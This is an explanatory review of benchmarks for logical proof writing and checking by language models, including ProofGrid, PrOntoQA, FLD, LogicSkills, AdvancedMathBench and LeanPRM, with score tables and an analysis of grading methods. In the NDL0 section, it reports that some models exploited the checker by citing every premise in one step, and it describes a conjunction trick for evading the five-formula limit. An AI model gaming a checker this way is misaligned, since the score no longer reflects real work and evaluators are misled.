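The checking task has 300 proofs, half of them correct. An automated prover wrote 38, and the researchers planted errors in some of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest, where any errors are the models' own. Most are short, with a median of 29 lines.

A model must decide whether each proof is correct. If it rejects one, it must also give the line of the first error, describe the error and classify it as a syntax error, a type error (a rule applied to the wrong kind or number of formulas) or a logic error (a step that cites an unavailable formula or yields a different conclusion from the one stated). The model earns a point for a rejection only if it identifies the same error as the program.

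| Model | Full task | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60% | 69% |
| o3 | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 97% |

Verdict accuracy overstates how well the weaker models check proofs. GPT-4o scores 51%, about what guessing would get, and drops to 23% when it also has to find the errors. Even o3 loses ten points. Gemini 3.1 Pro loses only three, so when its verdict is correct, it has nearly always found the actual error.

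The full-task score has its own bias toward models that readily accept proofs, because a model earns the point for a correct proof just by accepting it. A model that accepted all 300 proofs without reading them would score 50%, more than twice as much as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. This bias explains part of Llama 3.1 405B's lead in the middle of the table, since Llama accepted 84% of the proofs while DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300.

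Some wrong rejections come from a misread rule. GPT-5 rejected a step that derived A from "A or ~B" and B. The rule requires B and one side of the "or" to be complementary, meaning that one is the negation of the other. The prompt defines this relation as symmetric, but GPT-5 treated B as not complementary to ~B. In other cases, the model's explanation contradicts its rejection. GPT-4.1 once filled the error-description field with a long argument that concluded the proof was correct.

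Models wrote many of these proofs, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou found no good evidence that models were more lenient toward their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% on its own proofs and 89% on o3's, and o3 scored lower on its own proofs than on Gemini's.

### Larger steps with NDL0

Proofs of harder problems would be very long if a model had to name a rule for every step. For these problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou use NDL0, which keeps `assume` blocks but replaces all 24 rules with one kind of step:

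```
conclusion from formula-1, formula-2, ...
```

The checker first confirms that the cited formulas are available. It then passes them, along with the negation of the conclusion, to a SAT solver, which determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies them all. If none does, the conclusion follows and the checker accepts the step.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou think this is closer to mathematical writing, where authors normally say that a claim follows from certain earlier results without naming a rule of logic. But it also allowed a proof to cite every premise and conclude the goal in a single step, which left all the work to the solver. OpenAI models submitted such proofs, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou limited each step to five cited formulas.

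A small pigeonhole problem shows how the limit works. Two pigeons each stop at one of two resting places and then fly on to a hole. There is only one hole, and it has room for one pigeon. Let a1 and a2 mean that the first pigeon rests at place 1 or place 2, and b1 and b2 the same for the second pigeon. Let h1 and h2 mean that the pigeon at place 1 or place 2 goes into the hole. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's constraints, with the letters changed, are:

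```
premise-1 := (a1 | a2)         the first pigeon rests somewhere
premise-2 := (b1 | b2)         the second pigeon rests somewhere
premise-3 := (a1 ==> ~b1)      they can't share place 1
premise-4 := (a2 ==> ~b2)      they can't share place 2
premise-5 := (a1 ==> h1)       a pigeon at place 1 goes into the hole
premise-6 := (b1 ==> h1)
premise-7 := (a2 ==> h2)       a pigeon at place 2 goes into the hole
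premise-8 := (b2 ==> h2)
premise-9 := (h1 ==> ~h2)      the hole takes only one pigeon
```

The premises contradict one another, so the task is to derive `false`. Without the limit, a model could cite all nine premises and finish in one step. With it, the model has to find something useful to prove on the way. One solution takes three steps:

```
h1 from premise-1, premise-2, premise-4, premise-5, premise-6;
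h2 from premise-1, premise-2, premise-3, premise-7, premise-8;
false from h1, h2, premise-9
```

In the first step, the solver assumes that h1 is false. Premises 5 and 6 then rule out a pigeon at place 1, so both pigeons must be at place 2, which premise 4 forbids. The second step works the same way with the places swapped. A pigeon from each place must therefore go to the hole, but the hole holds only one. Most ProofGrid problems differ slightly in that they leave one of the contradictory formulas out of the premises and require the solver to derive its negation. If the removed formula were premise-9, the third step would derive `~(h1 ==> ~h2)` from h1 and h2.

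A model could easily get around the limit by using one step to join the first five premises with "and", then deriving `false` from that formula and the other four premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou know about this trick but haven't seen a model use it, and they say that limiting the number of joined premises would prevent it. A subtler weakness is that the model doesn't have to show why a step is valid. In the pigeonhole proof, the solver works out each step. The model gets credit for choosing h1 and h2 as intermediate results, which takes a different skill from writing out a proof in NDL.

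### The harder writing tasks

The 200 PL2 problems are about faulty circuits and use the ordinary rules of NDL. Each premise describes one gate. For example, N3 ==> (G3 <==> (G1 & B)) means that if gate 3 is working normally, its output is true exactly when G1 and B are both true. The problem also states that the circuit's output should be true but is false, and the model has to prove that at least one gate is broken. A typical problem has 10 premises and 18 letters.

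The 300 PL3 problems use NDL0 and come from eight families, several of which logicians use to test automated provers.

| Family | Problems | What the problem is about |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dependencies | 40 | A long chain of tasks, each of which depends on earlier ones |
| Pyramids | 10 | Layers of tasks, with two ways to complete each task |
| Graph colouring | 70 | A graph that three colours are not enough for |
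| De Bruijn | 15 | An odd number of statements in a ring, so that two neighbours must agree |
| Pigeonhole | 30 | Too few resting places or holes for the pigeons |
| Tseitin | 60 | A graph in which an odd total would have to equal an even one |
| Subset cardinality | 70 | Conflicting demands to select at least half and at most half of a graph's edges |
| Counting | 5 | Equal groups that the number of objects doesn't allow |

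Corrected accuracy on both tasks is much lower for most models than on PL1.

| Model | PL2 writing | PL3 writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 46% |
| Grok-4 | 26% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 44% |
| o3 | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 shared first place on the easy problems but scored only 14% on the circuits. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that such models lack a core ability the task requires. That may be too strong, because all 200 problems follow one template. As they concede, a model that finds the method for one circuit may be able to solve all but the largest. Part of the large gap may therefore depend on whether a model found that method.

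The PL3 average also hides large differences between models and between problem families. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every De Bruijn problem, but GPT-5.1 solved 53% of them and Gemini 3 Pro only 20%. Most of the strongest models solved all the dependency and pyramid problems, but no model reached 40% on subset cardinality. Problem size doesn't explain why some families are harder, since some of the easy families have larger problems than the hard ones.

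The Tseitin family shows that a fact can be easy to explain but hard to prove from formulas. Each point in a graph has a letter that is true when an odd number of the edges at that point are "on". Every edge touches two points, so an edge that is on counts twice, and the number of true letters must be even. The model has to prove that a given odd number of them can't be true. A person who sees the double counting can explain this in two sentences. But the formulas contain no numbers, and no small group of them is contradictory, so the model has to combine many small facts to reach a contradiction.

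Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this as evidence that language models are good at spotting local contradictions and poor at finding patterns that involve the whole problem. The low scores fit that explanation, but some of the difficulty comes from the language, because even a model that finds the counting argument can't express it directly in NDL0. Tseitin and subset-cardinality problems pose the same difficulty for automated provers that combine formulas two at a time.

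Models sometimes found shorter proofs than a conventional prover. For one simple dependency problem, a translated proof from the prover Vampire derives 16 intermediate results before reaching the goal, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4 all found the same eight-step proof.

### Tasks that no model has solved

For three of the challenge tasks, Arkoudas and Batzoglou made PL1 proofs much longer, mostly between 300 and 1,000 lines. They gave 50 problems of each type to four models.

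| Model | Checking, full task | Masking | Gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 32% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 38% | 51% |

With only 50 problems, most of these scores have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so small differences mean little, but the change in ranking between tasks is too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did well at checking and almost completely failed at the other two tasks, while GPT-5.4 did best at those and worst at checking. Producing proof text and judging it appear to be partly separate skills.

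Even the best model checked proofs less accurately than one that accepted every proof would have. Of the 50 proofs, 41 are correct, so accepting them all would get 82% of the verdicts right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest verdict accuracy at 69%, which means about 15 wrong verdicts. Only nine of the proofs contain an error, so it must have rejected at least six correct ones.

The masking problems are long but not very intricate. Almost every step still shows at least one of its formulas or its rule, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou made steady progress on them by hand. They conclude that the problems are difficult because a solver must keep track of hundreds of lines without making a mistake. The limits they set on the models may also have lowered the scores. On this task each model had 100,000 reasoning tokens and 30 minutes, and a problem with no answer by then counted as a failure. A larger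 budget helped Leanstral greatly on PutnamBench, so more time might raise these scores too.

These results are also several months old. Arkoudas and Batzoglou submitted the extended version in April 2026, and the newest models they tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early that year. They did not test the models that scored 100% on ProofBench in October. The challenge tasks were unsolved in the spring but may have been solved since.

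### Training a model on a small logic

Arkoudas and Batzoglou test models without training them further. Xia and colleagues also chose a small logic and a strict checker, but they wanted to find out whether training could teach a model to write the proofs. They regard Boolean logic as a simple test case for reasoning in general, and argue that a model that can't learn it is unlikely to handle anything more complicated.

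Training requires thousands of correct proofs, and few exist in this format, so Xia and colleagues wrote a program that generates them. It works backwards from a random goal. Suppose the goal is r. The program can pick another formula at random, say q, and derive r by modus ponens from q and q → r. It can then assume each of these two formulas, derive it in the same way, or use it without further proof if it is an instance of an axiom. For example, it might assume q → r and derive q from p and p → q. If it then assumes p and p → q, the result is a problem with three assumptions, the goal r, and a proof that is correct by construction.

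Working backwards is fast because the program creates the formulas it needs and never has to search for two that fit together. The same idea would work for natural deduction.

Xia and colleagues then generate more proofs with a method they call Template Transformation, which replaces each letter in a proof with a random formula, the same one wherever that letter occurs. If x → y replaces p in the example, p → q becomes (x → y) → q, and every step is still valid. A model trained on many such variants should learn the structure of the proof instead of particular letters.

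Two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, were trained on 9,000 proofs. For comparison, GPT-4o was given between one and nine worked examples in the prompt, and its results were averaged. A proof's depth is roughly the number of modus ponens steps stacked on top of one another.

| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 67% | 48% | 26% |
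| Llama 8B, before training | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Llama 8B, trained without transformation | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 8B, trained with transformation | 98% | 66% | 32% |
| Llama 1B, trained with transformation | 54% | 30% | 4% |

The transformation clearly helped the larger model at depths 7 and 10. At depth 13 the improvement was only four points, which is two problems if the test had 50 problems at that depth, as Xia and colleagues' test of different depths did. The transformation also helped both models with longer formulas. But accuracy fell sharply when the program transformed more than about 70% of the training examples.

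All the models did worse on deeper proofs. Xia and colleagues argue that any method should, because deciding what follows from a set of Boolean formulas is believed to take exponential time in the worst case. This argument is weak, because a worst-case result is about the hardest possible problems and doesn't establish that randomly generated problems of depth 13 are hard.

The study supports one part of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's case. With a small logic, designers can generate as many new problems as they want, each guaranteed to have a proof, so they can keep test problems out of the training data. But the study also shows a weakness in relying on a language that models learn only from the prompt. Llama 8B went from almost nothing to 98% after training on 9,000 examples, and the 2025 release of ProofGrid included more than 10,000 problems with proofs. If a developer trained a model on those,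 NDL would no longer be new to it, and a high score would partly reflect practice.

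## The case for keeping problems and proofs in English

A model that has to answer in NDL or Lean can fail even when its reasoning is sound, and so can a person. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that formally proving an olympiad problem may require familiarity with Mathlib as well as mathematical education.

The argument for English is that a test of whether a model can argue correctly should let it argue in the language it uses most, without also testing whether it can write something close to computer code. Mathematicians publish proofs in prose with some symbols, and language models learn mostly from human writing and usually write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. However, proofs written this way are difficult to grade.

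### Sentences generated from logic

An older way to avoid the grading problem is to have a program build a formal proof and then translate it into English, so the designer knows a correct proof before any model sees the question. Saparov and He (2022) used this method in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* to create the PrOntoQA dataset. Their program generates a small hierarchy of categories, picks a starting point and moves up one category at a time, using modus ponens at each step. A simple grammar turns every formula into a sentence.

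Here is part of one problem, with the formulas that the model doesn't see:

| Sentence | Hidden logical form | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Each cat is a carnivore. | for every x, cat(x) → carnivore(x) | Step 1 |
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | for every x, carnivore(x) → not herbivorous(x) | Step 2 |
| Carnivores are mammals. | for every x, carnivore(x) → mammal(x) | None |
| Fae is a cat. | cat(fae) | Starting fact |
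| True or false: Fae is not herbivorous. | not herbivorous(fae) | Goal |

The stored proof first derives that Fae is a carnivore, then that Fae is not herbivorous. To grade a model's reasoning, the program runs the grammar backwards to turn each sentence into a formula, then checks whether that formula follows from earlier ones. If it can't parse a sentence, it marks the step as wrong, so the model has to keep to the simple style of the worked examples in the prompt.

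The program can also detect a valid step that doesn't help, such as "Fae is a mammal" when it follows from the premises but leads away from the goal. Saparov and He found that GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback, usually made valid individual steps, even about invented categories. But when several valid steps were available, the models sometimes chose an unhelpful one and often never got back to the goal. They made this mistake much less often when the categories matched the real world, so real-world knowledge was still helping them.

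PrOntoQA tests only modus ponens. In 2023 Saparov and colleagues released PrOntoQA-OOD, which has six deduction rules, can combine them in one proof, and varies the depth and width of proofs. "OOD" stands for "out of demonstration", because the test problems can differ from the examples in the prompt. Two of the rules, proof by cases and proof by contradiction, need temporary assumptions, as they do in natural deduction.

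In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on PrOntoQA-OOD. They report a jump in performance on proof by cases between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and on proof by contradiction between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. These rules also have the longest chains of reasoning, so the temporary assumptions may not be why they were hard. The models also came from different families with different training data, so an exact size threshold is doubtful.

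Morishita, Morio and colleagues wanted a less arbitrary choice of rules for *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023). Their generator, FLD, uses a set of basic rules from which all other valid rules of first-order logic can in principle be derived. First-order logic adds "every" and "some" to propositional logic. The program joins randomly chosen rules into a proof, fills in the formulas and adds at most about 20 irrelevant facts, many similar in form to the relevant ones.

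The program then puts random words into sentence templates. The formula F(a) → G(b) has the template "If a F, then b G". With "run" for F, "answer" for G, "the hamburger" for a and "Peter" for b, it becomes "If the hamburger runs, then Peter answers." Because the words are random, a model's knowledge of the world doesn't help it. The model must decide whether the facts prove a hypothesis, disprove it or do neither, and give the proof steps. To create a case where they do neither, the program deletes some of the facts that the proof needs.

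| Model | Answer correct, depth up to 3 | Answer and proof correct, depth up to 3 | Answer correct, depth up to 8 | Answer and proof correct, depth up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, ten examples in the prompt | 52.4% | 12.8% | 49.4% | 3.2% |
| T5, trained on 30,000 examples | 91.6% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 44.4% |

Morishita and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes reached the right answer through a wrong proof. It also drew conclusions that didn't follow, misread double negatives and rarely labelled a question as open. But GPT-4 had only ten examples of what a proof step should look like, while T5, a much smaller model, had 30,000. The expected steps are also partly symbolic, such as "fact1 & fact3 -> The Earth has seasons". A model given problems in English therefore still has to use notation if the grader requires proofs in a fixed format.

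### Separate scores for separate skills

Someone who uses formal logic to settle an argument in English has to translate the sentences correctly as well as reason from them. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, test these abilities separately. They use a limited part of first-order logic, in which a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows. Their 1,500 problems cover three skills:

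- **Translation (600 problems).** The model turns a sentence into a formula. "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀x (Fx → Gx), where ∀x means "for every x", F stands for "is a rath" and G for "is uffish".
- **Validity (600 problems).** The model reads several premises and picks out which of six conclusions must be true. Only one of them follows.
- **Countermodels (300 problems).** The model describes a small imaginary world in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false.

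The argument "All raths are uffish. Zindle is uffish. So Zindle is a rath" is invalid, as a countermodel with two objects, 0 and 1, shows. Both objects are uffish, only 0 is a rath, and Zindle is object 1, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The actual countermodel problems are written in symbols, use three objects and have more premises.

GPT-4o first tidies up the models' responses, and it did this accurately in 98–99% of the 100 responses checked. The Z3 solver then checks the formulas and countermodels and accepts any correct answer. The validity and translation scores below are for the English problems.

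| Model | Validity | Translation | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76% | 81% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 85% | 89% |
| o3 | 99% | 94% | 99% |

A single overall score would hide most of these differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat average 62% and 64% over the three columns, but Gemini scores 18 points higher on judging validity and 22 points lower on countermodels. Gemini would look almost equal to Qwen3-32B on a validity test alone, though Qwen3-32B builds nearly seven times as many correct countermodels.

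Rabern and colleagues suggest that the older models may judge validity without reliably translating the premises or looking for counterexamples. That is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways. A model can pass a validity problem by picking the most likely of six sentences, whereas a countermodel has to specify every name and property correctly. Most failed countermodels were complete but made at least one premise false, so formatting was not the main problem.

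The translation scores support the case for English, at least for older models. If GPT-4o had to formalize an English argument before proving anything, it would start from a wrong formula more than a quarter of the time, so a low score could be a poor measure of how well it writes proofs. The problem is much smaller for o3, and probably for the stronger models released since.

Half of the translation and validity problems replace English words with nonsense words, as in the rath example. Unfamiliar words alone don't seem to hurt, since the average validity score was 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense, and the average translation score was 70.7% in English and 69.2% in nonsense. The test can't show whether knowledge would help, though, because its English sentences are about things like donkeys kicking monkeys, and no model could know in advance whether they are true.

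### Proofs that need a judge

LogicSkills can be graded exactly because its answers are formulas, small worlds and numbers. A proof in free prose is harder to grade. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) ran into this problem in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, when they tested o4-mini on definitions from SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology. The model had to pick out the definitions that supported a conclusion and then derive it. Among answers in the required format, the chosen and correct definitions overlapped by an average of 99% in logical notation and 96% in English.

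This small difference supports both sides. English made the selection only slightly harder, but the notation didn't hurt the model's performance. A program could check derivations in notation, 80% of which were fully correct, but it couldn't check derivations in English, so Yang and colleagues have no score for those.

Someone therefore has to read the proofs. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so benchmark designers increasingly use language models as judges. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in mathematics examined 888 model-written proofs for university and doctoral-exam problems. They read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. ProofGrid's checking task, by contrast, stops at the first error.

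A model acting as judge must say whether each proof is valid and explain why. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs it accepts and the share of invalid proofs it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything gets zero, unlike on ProofGrid. A stricter version of the score counts a correct verdict only if the explanation is also good, which another model assesses by comparing it with the experts' notes. Its assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time.

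| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score for verdicts | Score including reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the best score when the scoring counts reasons, but about a fifth of its correct rejections had inadequate explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed half of the invalid proofs, although it scored 94% on ProofGrid's main checking task. The mathematics here is harder, but the standard is less definite, because a reader of prose has to decide whether the author has left out too much, while a program can check whether a line of NDL follows a rule.

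As a judge, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as an error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, mostly ones with faulty reasoning. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the better provers were usually better at rejecting invalid proofs, but they also tended to reject more valid ones.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaced the expert readers with Lean. A Claude model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in prose and once in Lean, without seeing any error messages. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. The researchers labelled every prose step before the first failure as correct, and the failing step and everything after it as incorrect. Another model filtered out proofs that failed only because of the Lean code.

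The LeanPRM-Bench test set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs. A judge labels each prose step and gets credit for a proof only if every label is right, which in practice means accepting a correct proof or finding the exact step where an incorrect one first fails. A judge that labeled every step as correct would score 50%. Averaged over three runs, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 75.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 78.3% and Claude Opus 5 80.3%.

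In one set of runs, all four models mislabelled the same 26 proofs, though some of these may not be model errors. The models accepted all 19 steps of one such proof. Its last step, "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i," contains no error, but the proof is labelled "incorrect" because it stops there without reaching its conclusion.

Other labels are wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-examine samples of failed steps without seeing the labels. For each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. The researchers think most of these steps were correct but their Lean versions had failed for formal reasons. If LeanPRM-Bench had the same error rate, a perfect judge would score only about 78%, roughly what the best models get. This estimate is rough because the samples were small and the auditor was a model, but the benchmark may have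 little room left to measure improvement.

### If the judge makes mistakes

The main objection to prose proofs is that grading them is unreliable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou present mechanical grading as a central advantage of ProofGrid, since the same proof always gets the same verdict and no person or model has to be trusted. When a fallible judge grades a proof, the score reflects the judge's errors as well as the ability of the model that wrote the proof.

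AdvancedMathBench shows how large the effect could be. Kong and colleagues also use it to test proof writing on 245 problems, where GPT-5.5 got the top scores, 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. They graded the proofs with a model trained on expert annotations, which reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds the proof valid every time. On 94 proofs held out from training, this model accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, clearly outperforming GPT-5.5 as a judge.

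If these rates applied to the whole benchmark, a model whose proofs were all correct would score 79%, and one whose proofs were all wrong would score 15%. GPT-5.5's score of 64.5% would mean that about 77% of its proofs were correct, and its score of 48.9% would mean that about 53% were. The real corrections may be smaller or larger, because the researchers tested the judge on proofs chosen for their difficulty.

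Supporters of English tests can answer that a known error can be corrected in this way. They can also argue that comparisons between models are still fair if the judge treats every model alike, but this is doubtful. GPT-5.5 failed most often because its overall approach was wrong. Intern-S2-Preview, a weaker model, failed mostly because of faulty reasoning within the proof, which was also the most common error in the invalid proofs that judges accepted. A judge could therefore overrate the weaker model more than the stronger one.

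A better reply is that formal tests also misjudge mathematics. If the formal statement is right, Lean will not accept a wrong proof, but it can reject a good argument over a detail of the code. In the LeanPRM audit, the auditor found the mathematics sound in 77% to 93% of cases where the other model had traced the failure to the Lean code, for example to a rewrite in the wrong direction. Failures traced to the code made up over a third of all the incorrect proofs before the researchers removed them. A judge who reads English can accept sound arguments that Lean rejects, but will sometimes accept bad ones too.

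Benchmarks written in English can also cover subjects that are awkward to formalize. AdvancedMathBench has 23 undergraduate problems in statistics and 33 in probability, while PutnamBench has few in probability.

Judges are also improving. On a separate set of 987 olympiad proofs with human grades, the four commercial models in the LeanPRM study averaged between 81% and 85% accuracy across correct and incorrect proofs. Lean can also help train smaller judges. A model with 4 billion parameters rose from 48.2% to 74.7% on LeanPRM-Bench after training on Lean's labels, compared with 60.3% after the same amount of training on human labels. It reached only 66% on the human-graded olympiad proofs, so it can't yet replace the larger models.

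## Whether small errors should be forgiven

Benchmarks in Lean normally reject a proof for even a small error, though on ProofBench models can correct their own code before they submit it. Models on ProofGrid cannot, so under strict rules a missing semicolon would make a correct argument fail. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore score proofs with both a strict checker and a forgiving one.

### How the forgiving checker works

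The checker first repairs the text of the proof. It inserts missing braces, adds or deletes semicolons and turns square brackets into round ones. It also corrects a common mistake with the word `BY`, which in NDL has to follow a formula. Llama 3.1 405B put a name there instead:

```
C-or-not-A-to-not-B BY mp on left, antecedent;
```

The checker replaces `BY` with `:=`, the symbol that attaches a name to a result, and the step becomes legal.

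Next, the checker runs the repaired proof one step at a time. If a step misuses a rule in a minor way, the checker lets it pass and continues. These are typical cases:

| The model's step | What the rule really gives | Why the step is still valid |
|---|---|---|
| C, by `left-and` on A & C | A | "A and C" entails both A and C |
| B & A, from a rule that joins A and B | A & B | The order makes no difference to the truth |
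| A, from a rule that ends in a double negation | ~~A | "Not not A" is true exactly when A is |
| B \| D, by `left-either`, when only D is available | Nothing, because `left-either` needs B | "B or D" follows from D as well |

The run ends at the first error the checker can't tolerate. The proof then fails, and the checker records the type of error.

In the 2025 version of ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou repaired only syntax errors and left misused rules for later work, so a corrected score from 2025 does not measure the same thing as one from 2026.

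One of the 400 problems in the basic writing task, PL1, shows why they went further. It gives four assumptions:

1. Either A implies "not (E or not C)", or B is false and "C or E" is true.
2. Either E is both true and false, or B implies F.
3. E is true.
4. B is true.

The goal has two parts, "B or C" and "B implies both F and not A". Gemini 2.5 Pro explained in English how to prove both. "B or C" follows from B. E can't be both true and false, so by assumption 2, B implies F, and F is true. To show that A is false, suppose it is true. If the first half of assumption 1 holds, E must be false, which contradicts assumption 3. If the second half holds, B must be false, which contradicts assumption 4. So A is false.

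Gemini then had to write this in NDL, where the four assumptions form one long "and" formula. It bracketed the first two together. With P for that pair, the proof that Arkoudas and Batzoglou print begins like this:

```
assume h1 := (P & E & B) {
  P-and-E := (P & E) BY left-and on h1;
  B-alone := B BY right-and on h1;
  ...
}
```

According to the prompt, a chain of "and"s groups to the right, so `P & E & B` means `P & (E & B)`. The rule `left-and` therefore gives `P`, but Gemini's proof treats the result as `P & E`. On the next line, `right-and` gives `E & B`, but the proof treats the result as `B`. A strict checker stops at the first error, so the whole proof scores zero. If NDL grouped to the left, both lines would be correct. The grouping doesn't affect the argument, because all three parts must be true either way.

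However, this was more than a typing slip. Gemini wrote in a comment inside the proof that it was assuming the left grouping, which contradicts a rule of the language stated in the prompt.

### Which errors a checker can safely overlook

A checker keeps a list of available formulas, which starts with the premises. If every formula it adds follows from those already on the list, then the goal, which is added last, follows from the premises. This is true whatever the rules are called, so a checker can ignore a wrong rule name if the stated conclusion follows anyway, as it does in every row of the table above.

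Syntax repairs are also safe because the checker still has to check the repaired proof. A repair that puts a brace in the wrong place may change where an assumption ends, so the repaired proof may differ from the intended one, but it can't pass unless it is valid. All this assumes that the repair code has no bugs, and a forgiving checker has more code to trust than a strict one.

Sometimes the checker also has to work out what the model wanted. GPT-5.2 had the premise B <==> A and wrote:

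```
B-implies-A := right-iff on premise-1;
```

Here `right-iff` gives A ==> B. The step states no formula to compare this with, so the name GPT-5.2 used is the only immediate sign that the step was meant to give the opposite implication. The checker allows this error too. Even a wrong guess about the intended direction would do no harm, because "B if and only if A" entails both implications.

Accepting other misused rules would let falsehoods through. Modus tollens derives "not B" from "B implies A" and "not A", but Grok-4 applied it to B ==> A and ~B. Both formulas hold when B is false and A is true, so a checker that accepted "not A" from them could go on to accept a false theorem. The forgiving checker rejects the step.

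A checker has to test more than whether each step is valid, and it must not supply reasoning that the model was supposed to write. In the writing tasks the goal always follows from the premises, so a checker that accepted every valid step would accept a proof consisting only of the goal.

A proof by the model DeepSeek Reasoner is close to that limit. To derive q from "p or r", it showed that p implies q and that r implies `false`, then applied the rule `cases`. Most readers would accept this, since r is impossible and only p remains. But `cases` requires both implications to end in q. To repair the step, the checker would have to assume r, derive `false`, infer q from it and close the assumption. Arkoudas and Batzoglou decided that this would be writing the proof rather than checking it, so their checker rejects the step. They concede that corrected accuracy may therefore be a little too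 low.

That decision was debatable, but a proof by GPT-5 leaves much less room for doubt. The goal was "A and C", and the hard part was deriving A. GPT-5 split the problem into two cases, "not C" and A, and in the "not C" case it cited A without having derived it. A does follow from the premises. If A were false, B and C would both be false, but one premise makes C true whenever B and C have the same truth value, so C would be both true and false. GPT-5 didn't produce this argument, so a checker that filled the gap would be doing the hard part of the proof itself.

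### What the repairs do to the scores

Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored 24 models on the 400 PL1 problems with both checkers. In the table below, the clean share is strict accuracy divided by corrected accuracy. It estimates the fraction of proofs accepted with repairs allowed that needed none. The last column is each model's average number of repairs per problem across all 400.

| Model | Corrected | Strict | Gain | Clean share | Repairs per proof |
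|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% | 6 | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% | 14 | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 60% | 34 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60% | 21% | 39 | 0.35 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% | 5 | 0.67 | 3.0 |

Across the 24 models the mean gain is 19 points. GPT-4o has the smallest, at 5 points, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 the largest, at 39.

Models in the middle gain most, and a little algebra shows why:

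gain = corrected accuracy × (1 − clean share)

This only rearranges the subtraction, but it shows that a large gain needs both many sound arguments and many slips. DeepSeek-R1-0528 has both and gains 39 points (60 × 0.65). The gain is small for Claude Opus 4.5, which has many sound arguments but hardly any slips, and for GPT-4o, which has many slips but few sound arguments. GPT-5 has the same clean share as GPT-4o, 0.67, but gains 30 points because its corrected accuracy is 92%.

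The clean share is a limited measure of care. It covers only the proofs that eventually pass, and those differ from model to model. GPT-4o's 60 or so successes are probably among the shortest and easiest problems, which offer few chances to slip, so its 0.67 is less impressive than GPT-5's. With so few proofs, GPT-4o's figure also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The clean share treats a proof with one missing semicolon the same as a proof with ten misused rules, and it doesn't measure how many of the failed proofs had a good plan.

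The choice of checker also changes the ranking. The same four models lead on both scores, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from fifth place to eighth under the strict checker, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 drops from twelfth to joint nineteenth. DeepSeek-R1-0528 beats Claude Sonnet 4 by 60% to 46% when small errors are repaired, but loses by 33% to 21% when they are not. Both differences are too large to be chance.

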